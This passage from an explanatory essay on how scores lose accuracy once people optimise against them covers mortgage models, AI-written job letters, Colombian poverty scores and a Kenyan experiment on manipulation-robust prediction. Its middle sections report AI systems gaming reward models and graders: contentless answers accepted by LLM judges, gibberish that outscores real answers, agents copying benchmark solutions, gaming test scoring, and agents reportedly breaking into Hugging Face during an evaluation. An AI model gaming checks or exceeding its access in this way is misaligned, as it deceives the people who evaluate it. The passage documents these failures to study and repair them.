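Falling house prices, the most obvious alternative explanation, account for only part of the underprediction. Owners who can't sell for enough to repay the loan are more likely to default, but a national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Loans from 2001 to 2004 therefore had two years of rising prices, and the model still underpredicted their defaults by 4 to 8 points. Prices clearly mattered for later loans. When Rajan and colleagues gave the retrained model the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known, the underprediction fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006.

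Interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score became more similar. This counts against another possible explanation, that selling loans gave lenders cheaper funds and so made riskier borrowers worth lending to. In that case, rates should have spread out, since lenders would charge the riskier borrowers more.

Borrowers might also have gamed their credit scores. A score inflated to get a loan should drop soon afterwards, so Rajan and colleagues tracked scores in a separate dataset. Drops within a year were more common among borrowers with high scores, where the model's errors were smaller, and no more common among borrowers with little documentation. Gaming by borrowers therefore doesn't seem to explain the pattern. They add that a careful lender could have spotted an inflated score in the borrower's credit report, so even successful gaming would partly reflect the lender's failure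 to check. This makes their explanation hard to refute, because almost anything a lender failed to notice can count as soft information.

The researchers observed the loss of accuracy directly, by comparing predictions with actual defaults, but they inferred its cause. They couldn't see what loan officers knew, and they had figures on loan sales only for the whole market, so other changes over the same years could have contributed. The journal version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that interest rates became worse predictors of default as lenders sold more loans. This fits the idea that lenders had stopped using what they knew about borrowers to set interest rates.

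The main challenge comes from *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), which covers millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit. Both logistic regressions and newer machine learning methods could be very inaccurate at predicting default on loans from years they were not trained on. This remained true after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had largely disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock blame changes over time in how borrowers' features at the start of a loan relate to later events that trigger default. Training on loans from both good and bad economic times generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the machine learning method they tried.

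So default models can fail even if the number of loans lenders sell doesn't change. But general instability doesn't explain why the errors were concentrated among borrowers with little documentation. These borrowers lived largely in the same areas as those with full documentation, and the prediction errors for them remained larger after the researchers allowed for house prices. They may have been more vulnerable to an economic downturn in other ways, and the effect of that would be hard to separate from the effect of a lack of checks.

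Credit rating agencies don't seem to have corrected for the problem in time. Investors bought shares in pools of loans, and the safest shares had a cushion because other investors took the first losses. If the agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, pools with larger prediction errors should have had larger cushions, but Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relation between the two. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

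### Job applications after ChatGPT

Written job applications are a clearer case of people changing what an evaluator measures. Writing a letter for a particular job takes effort, and that effort may be easier or more worthwhile for a good worker, so the letter can be a signal in Spence's sense. Language models can now write such a letter for anyone. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that employers there get around 60 applications within minutes, so they have to choose quickly.

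In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they were tailored to the job. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They estimated how much less a worker would have to charge to gain the same advantage as a better-tailored letter. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period after March 26, 2024. The dollar figures cover the applications that employers probably looked at.

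| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a letter one point better | about $9 | about $3 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The standard deviation of the tailoring score also rose, from 3.0 to 4.6, so the value per point gives a better idea of how much less weight employers gave to a given difference between letters, though they still gave it some.

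Before ChatGPT, letters that took workers longer to write were more tailored, even among applications by the same person. Among later letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Tailoring had also predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job and get five stars, but Galdin and Silbert report that it stopped doing so after language models spread. This is the most direct evidence that the letters themselves became less accurate predictors, although it covers only workers who were hired.

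In a simulation, Galdin and Silbert found that if letters carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. They inferred ability from how workers had bid and how much effort they had put into applications before ChatGPT, assuming that better workers find that effort easier.

The real market shows much less sign of harm. After ChatGPT's release, the share of jobs for which employers hired someone was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99%. This may be because AI also helped weaker workers do the jobs. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which could also have changed how employers read letters.

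### One writing tool, before and after

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the site's writing tool, which launched on April 19, 2023 and produced a tailored letter in one click. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They measured tailoring on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post.

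Only workers on more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters. Access raised the tailoring that employers saw by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actual use raised it by about 1.3. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by about 5%. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the effect disappears if the two groups would have followed slightly different trends without the tool.

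In the November 2026 revision, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the tool was introduced, close to the 51% in Cui and colleagues' September 2025 draft. Before the tool, a tailoring score 0.1 higher went with a callback chance 0.37 percentage points higher. Afterwards, the difference was 0.18 percentage points, and tailoring no longer had a detectable link with job offers.

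Workers who didn't use the tool also lost some of the benefit of tailoring their letters. Employers couldn't see who had used it, and the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used other AI tools. The fall was also larger among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among those who hadn't (29%), perhaps because returning employers knew what applications used to look like.

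The 52% figure comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, without a control group. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and GPT-4 may account for part of the fall. After allowing for GPT-4, Cui and colleagues still found a fall in several months. They also found that the advantage of better tailoring had shrunk at every level of tailoring. So the explanation isn't that employers had always ignored differences between well-tailored letters and the tool weakened the link just by making most letters good.

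A weaker link between tailoring and callbacks shows that employers trusted letters less, but the letters may not have become less accurate, because employers could have overreacted to news about AI. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, so they can only infer a loss of accuracy from employers' behaviour. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback, after allowing for reputation and price.

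Employers turned to workers' past records instead. The link between reputation and callbacks rose by 22%, which agrees with Galdin and Silbert's dollar estimates. But they also estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers, so reputation is a poor substitute for an informative letter. It also doesn't help newcomers, and 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site.

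Price doesn't seem to have become more important on Freelancer.com. But *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that on Upwork, a similar site, hourly rates became more important to clients and workers' profiles less important after ChatGPT's release, in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Profiles may have become less believable, or clients may have cared less about a worker's skills once AI could do more of the work. The second explanation fits Freelancer.com less well, since reputation became more important to employers there.

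### Whose letters AI improves

Cowgill and colleagues argue that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on which candidates benefit most. As with credit scores, applications become less informative if weaker candidates gain more, but they can become more informative if stronger ones do. Suppose a strong worker's letter would score 8 without AI and a weak worker's would score 4. If AI adds 3 points to the strong letter and 1 to the weak one, the difference grows from 4 points to 6.

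In an experiment with job applications and startup pitches, Cowgill and colleagues found that employers and investors chose between candidates less accurately when the candidates used AI. Cui and colleagues point out that these evaluators knew who had used AI, whereas employers on Freelancer.com did not. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that AI makes candidates harder to tell apart.

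On Freelancer.com, the tool helped weaker writers more. For workers whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation more tailored than average, the effect of access was about half as large. Editing, however, may have favored stronger writers. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but those who had written better letters before the tool spent longer revising it. A given worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent more time editing. This doesn't prove that editing helped, because workers may have spent more time on jobs that suited them. If editing did help, an employer might still learn something from a letter that someone had clearly revised.

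### Poverty scores in Colombia

Governments also use scores that people have reason to manipulate. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring households from 0 to 100, using interviews about topics such as housing and education. Poorer households got lower scores, and in cities those scoring up to 47 could qualify for subsidised health insurance and other help. Local officials ran the interviews, and in the late 1990s they received the formula for the score.

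Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked at how many households had each score over time. Around the time officials got the formula, a sharp drop appeared at the cut-off, with many households scoring just below it and far fewer just above. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using the benefits to win votes.

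Ordinary changes in poverty are very unlikely to produce such a pattern, because they would affect households on both sides of 47. The timing and the link with elections make false answers a more likely explanation, though some families might have avoided buying things that would raise their score. If the answers were false, the measured features changed while the households stayed as poor as before.

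A pile-up like this makes gaming visible even if nobody has checked how poor the households really are. Suppose the rest of the distribution suggests that about 800 households should score 47 and about 800 should score 48, but 1,000 are recorded at 47 and 600 at 48. Then about 200 households have probably moved across the cut-off, from 48 to 47, which would mean that about a fifth of those recorded at 47 don't belong there. The loss of accuracy is still an inference, because the scores alone can't show which households moved. It is probably greatest near the cut-off, where a small lie is enough to change the decision.

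## What happens when an AI system optimises against a score?

Applicants on Freelancer.com gamed employers one letter at a time. A training algorithm can do something similar automatically, by trying thousands of answers and reinforcing the ones that score best. The score often comes from a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer a score R, and under the usual formula the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

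P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person would prefer A is 88%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well, because asking people to judge every answer would cost too much.

A reward model can be gamed, like a credit score that borrowers know about. Its accuracy is tested on answers written before a language model was trained to score well on it, and that training changes which answers it has to score. This can happen without the language model intending to cheat, because when an answer gets a high score for a bad reason, training makes similar answers more likely.

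### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the answers' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution:

score = quality + error

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Its expected quality is:

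expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the expected quality is half the score, or about 1.8, and the other half is luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found it in models that control robots, where choosing from more candidates increasingly favoured those with overestimated scores.

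The winner's curse inflates the score but doesn't make selection harmful. An answer of quality 1.8 is much better than an average one, though a perfect judge would have picked one of quality 2.5. With 10,000 answers, the winner's score rises to 5.4 and its quality to 2.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if the winner's curse were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score.

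### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Quality falls only if the errors follow a different pattern. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that gets it a score of 10 from the reward model, although the answer's true quality is −3, and the other answers are as before.

| Answers to choose from | Score, no trick | Quality, no trick | Score, with trick | Quality, with trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
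| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −3.0 |

Selection mostly helps when there are few answers to choose from, because the trick seldom turns up, but among 10,000 answers it almost always turns up and is selected. The trick would barely affect the results of an ordinary test of the reward model, because it affects only 0.1% of answers.

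In the example, large errors are rare but more common than under a bell curve, and the trick answers are worse than average. If the trick answers were of average quality, selecting from 10,000 would do no better than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for training with a penalty on moving too far from the original model. Relaxing the penalty lets true quality keep rising if the errors have light tails, but if they have heavy tails, some models can reach any score while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future ones may not.

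The other condition is that the error depends on the answer. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to favour length even beyond the point where it helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the usual assumption that error and quality are independent, and gives a case in which pushing the score ever higher drives the true goal to zero.

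If unfamiliar answers cause the fall, penalising them should prevent it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested this by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. Ordinary best-of-n selection got better and then worse as n grew, but with the penalty it kept improving.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, because human judges would have been expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

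They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit and β the later harm, and both are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it would peak at about 150 answers and disappear at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself and can move it much further, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

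Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

The gold model was a convenient substitute for people, but it has errors of its own, so the experiment couldn't measure any harm from answers that the gold model also overrates. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Using GPT-4 to judge quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

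### Larger and better-trained reward models

Recent results also show that larger reward models help, but the most accurate one isn't always the best to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that smaller AI judges would prefer, then rated the stories with a larger reference judge. Enlarging a judge that gives only a verdict from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the best rating of the model trained against it from 1,488 to 1,719. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated model would win about 79% of comparisons with the other.

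Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference judge more often than verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, training with the verdict-only judges produced better writers. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

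The reference judge may have favoured stories from verdict-only training because it was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. A different AI judge preferred those stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one case, 94% of the stories from the best-rated stage of training had the same opening line.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a more detailed kind of score, in which an AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. They trained models on medical and science questions using a cheap judge, and regularly had a stronger judge from another company grade the answers to separate test questions. On the medical test, the cheap judge's score for the largest model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. These are the stronger judge's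 scores:

| Parameters in trained model | Medical, peak | Medical, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

A fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the answers also became more alike and more formulaic, which suggests that the models had learned what the weaker judge scored highly. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step raised the largest model's science score late in training by 7 points, though that score was still about 16 points below its peak.

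Training a larger model doesn't eliminate reward hacking either. The lowest rate in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward.

Reward models can also have weaknesses that ordinary text never reveals, much as image classifiers have adversarial examples. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2. On average, the model scored answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 at 17.5 and gibberish designed to fool it at 43.8. All 800 of these gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random gibberish scored −3.4, so the model wasn't rewarding just anything unfamiliar. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

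Training reward models on such failures helps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found bad answers that got high scores even from a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding such answers to a reward model's training data made later training against it more stable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit, although it relied partly on another AI judge to compare the results.

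Developers can also collect new preferences on the language model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gain, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with small models. Retraining reduced over-optimisation, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

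### Judges that accept empty answers

When a question has a known answer, a language model can judge responses by comparing them with that answer. A model trained against such a judge can still game it, though this seems much harder than gaming a prediction of what people like. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a model this way, its responses shrank to phrases like "Solution", which the judge marked as correct.

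In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
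|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted over four times as many contentless responses. Larger Qwen models were not consistently better. The smallest accepted the fewest contentless responses but was nearly useless as a judge. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did better than both the slightly smaller ones and the largest.

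The judge's retraining data included 20,000 opening sentences from longer solutions, all labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among them, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But the test responses were still of the same sort as those sentences, and a model in training might find another sort that fools the judge. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

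*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tracked a similar failure in a model being trained on mathematics problems. After 168 steps, the model began submitting empty answers, which the judge approved. Empty answers accounted for 200 of the judge's 216 wrong approvals in that run. Across ten runs, using a judge hardened against such attacks reduced the average number of wrong approvals from 655 to 42.

The same weakness can distort public rankings. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks language models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), one fixed response designed to fool the judge achieved a win rate of 86.5%, even though it ignored every question.

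### Benchmarks that reward the wrong thing

Many newer benchmarks give an AI agent a task, such as fixing a program or booking a flight, and check the result automatically. Some of these checks are so weak that an agent can pass without doing the task. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. Slides for a related audit, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it examined.

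*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that looks for ways to raise a benchmark's score without doing the tasks. The auditor found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. It could study each benchmark's code and was instructed to exploit it, so the results show that such gaming was possible but don't show how much of any published score was false.

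Some evidence suggests that models exploit such flaws without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records, and without those answers its score could have been as low as 61%. They also cite the evaluator METR, which saw two models from early 2025 game the scoring in more than 30% of test runs. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scoring worked.

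The US standards agency NIST found models cheating on coding and cybersecurity tests, and distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, a model finds the answer, for example in a walkthrough on the internet during the test. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in how the benchmark checks the work. Keeping the answers secret prevents solution contamination but not grader gaming, because a flawed check will accept wrong solutions even to new questions.

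Benchmark designers can repair many of these flaws once they look for them. Wang and colleagues alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. The share of tasks that their auditor could pass by cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of the four it reached zero within three rounds.

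## What helps when a model will be gamed?

A benchmark designer can repair a flawed check, but a lender can't stop borrowers from changing the features it measures. It can, however, predict how they will change them and choose its rule accordingly, which researchers call a *strategy-robust* approach. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, developed a way to do this with real data and tested it in Kenya. The method has three steps:

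1. Offer people random rewards for changing each feature, and measure how far they change it.
2. Use the results to predict how people would respond to any given rule.
3. Choose the rule with the lowest error on the data that would result.

The rule is a weighted sum of features, and the method assumes that the cost of changing a feature rises with the square of the change. If a feature has weight β, a person who wants a higher score changes it by:

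change = γβ / c

Here c measures how hard the feature is to change, and γ is the person's gaming ability. Ordinary training assumes the change is zero.

Suppose the outcome is twice the first feature plus the second. The features are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the first is ten times cheaper to change (c = 1, against c = 10). Gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the outcome. The lender can subtract the average effect of gaming from everyone's score, but differences between people remain. The expected squared error is then:

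error = (2 − β₁)² + (1 − β₂)² + (β₁² + β₂²/10)²

The first two terms come from using weights that don't match the true relation, and the last comes from gaming.

| Rule | Weight on cheap feature | Weight on costly feature | Error without gaming | Error with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to old data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Cheap feature left out | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

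The robust rule gives the easily gamed feature less weight than the one that is harder to game, although the easily gamed feature predicts the outcome better in the old data. It still gives that feature a little weight, which works better than leaving it out. If everyone were equally able to game the model, the first rule would be best. If people with better outcomes also found gaming easier, the method could even raise the weight on the easily gamed feature.

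### The Kenya experiment

Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan in 2018. They also cite a 2015 news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

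For the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how hard it was for participants to change each feature. Participants got a fixed payment in some weeks and, in others, a random reward for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening, or occasionally a penalty. They could earn at most 250 shillings a week from a challenge at first, and later 1,000 (about $10).

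People responded to the rewards, but they changed some behaviours much more than others. Each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, although this estimate is imprecise. Each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The researchers estimated that making calls was about 14 times as hard to manipulate as sending texts, and that incoming calls were harder still. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

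In the last eight weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a robust one. Each rule used at most three features. All participants learned the target and the reward, and some also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. For income, the weight on texts sent was about a quarter as large in the robust rule as in the standard one, while the weight on calls made was only 13% smaller.

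The table shows how far payments typically were from what people should have received, given their real characteristics. It combines eight targets, including income, marital status and a test of reasoning. (The figures are root mean squared errors.)

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
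| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the standard rule had when it was secret. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference for income alone could easily be.

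The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (August 2026) reports the same errors and checks whether earlier practice affected them. Among participants who had never been rewarded for any of the behaviours in the rule they faced, the robust rule still had the lower error when the rules were disclosed ($4.11 against $4.68), so practice doesn't explain its advantage.

The researchers chose targets partly because the two rules for them differed, and they acknowledge that such targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming. The predictions were also weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in reasoning scores, so paying everyone the same amount would have raised the error on those targets by only about 1.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method limits the damage from gaming than that it produces a useful score. The researchers also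 found mistakes in their calculations after the experiment began. Under their corrected model, the median robust rule they used still had 90% of the expected advantage of the best one.

The method doesn't seem to need precise costs. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, when the actual error was $4.64, but its prediction for the robust rules was only 11 cents too low. The appendix suggests that the method works by avoiding rules that would be especially easy to game. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using the guesses lowered the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs lowered it to $3.59. The guesses made no real difference for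 reasoning scores.

A lender may also not know all the ways people could respond. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* argues that weighted sums give the best worst-case guarantee in this case.

### Secrecy and retraining

Keeping the rule secret worked fairly well in Kenya. Participants who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded. Among participants who saw the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes did, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

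But participants faced each challenge for only a week, whereas borrowers can experiment for months and compare notes. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards did both alone. A secret rule may therefore work until someone discovers it, then fail without warning. Secrecy also harms honest applicants, who can't correct an error or work out what to improve if they don't know why a lender rejected them. European Union law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

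Companies often combine secrecy with regular retraining. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) argues that companies using this approach discover gaming only by making bad decisions. That may be acceptable for ranking web pages, but it can be very expensive in lending. The paper reports that several digital lenders cut back their lending after borrowers manipulated their scores.

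Retraining may also never settle on a good rule. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the most predictive of three features was also the easiest to change. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the gamed data cut that feature's weight almost to zero, and the error in use fell to about 1,490. But people then had little reason to change the feature, so it became informative again, and the next retraining restored its weight. The rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule's error was about 7 in both training and use.

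The researchers chose those numbers to show a large effect. In a simulation based on behaviour in Kenya, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for reasoning scores, retraining eventually did worse than leaving the rule unchanged.

### Randomised decisions and verified features

A lender can discourage gaming by approving some applicants at random. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when everyone with high debt use faked low debt use. Suppose a loan is worth $200 to each applicant and faking costs slightly more than $100. If the lender approves everyone with low debt use and a random half of the rest, faking raises an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth $100, which is less than faking costs, so nobody fakes.

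If d is the difference between the two approval rates, and nobody fakes, accuracy in percent is:

accuracy = 50 + 30d

With d = 0.5, the lender is right 65% of the time. But if faking cost only $10, d could be no more than 0.05, and accuracy would be 51.5%. Randomising therefore helps least when a feature is cheap to fake. It also treats identical applicants differently, and rejected applicants can keep applying until they are accepted by chance. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, keeping people unsure of the rule reduces gaming only if they dislike risk.

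Verification makes it harder to get away with false statements. A lender that can't check every application could check a tenth at random, but the penalty for lying would have to be large. Someone who can lie for free has a 90% chance of getting a $200 loan, so the penalty would have to exceed $1,800 to deter them. Even perfect verification doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. A borrower who gets a higher credit limit really does use a smaller share of their available credit, and a bank statement would confirm it.

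Developers can also limit a model to features that are hard to change. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats every feature as either impossible or effortless to change, when most fall in between. In their simulations, leaving out the easily changed features made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate. In extreme cases, no remaining feature predicted well enough for the method to use it.

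### The burden of stricter rules

Lenders can also respond to gaming by demanding more, as in the earlier example of a debt-use cut-off moved from 30% to 10%. Honest applicants then have to meet the stricter standard too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost as the *social burden*:

social burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | y = 1]

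This is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it, whether or not they choose to pay.

Suppose equal numbers of good borrowers have debt use of 5%, 15% and 25%, and lowering it costs $10 per percentage point. With a cut-off of 30%, they all qualify and the burden is zero. With a cut-off of 10%, they need to spend $0, $50 and $150, so the average burden is about $67. For a group that pays $20 per point, it is about $133. Members of that group with debt use of 25% would have to spend $300 to get a loan worth $200 to them, so they would give up.

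Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming must also impose a higher social burden. They also show that greater accuracy for the lender can widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The proof assumes that changing a feature never changes the outcome, and that features which make someone look more likely to repay are harder to acquire. They recommend choosing a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. Where to put it depends on how much the lender's losses matter compared with the burden on applicants.

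The Kenya results compare only prediction errors, so they leave out the effort people waste on gaming, which may be large even when the score stays as accurate as before.

### Rewarding causes of the outcome

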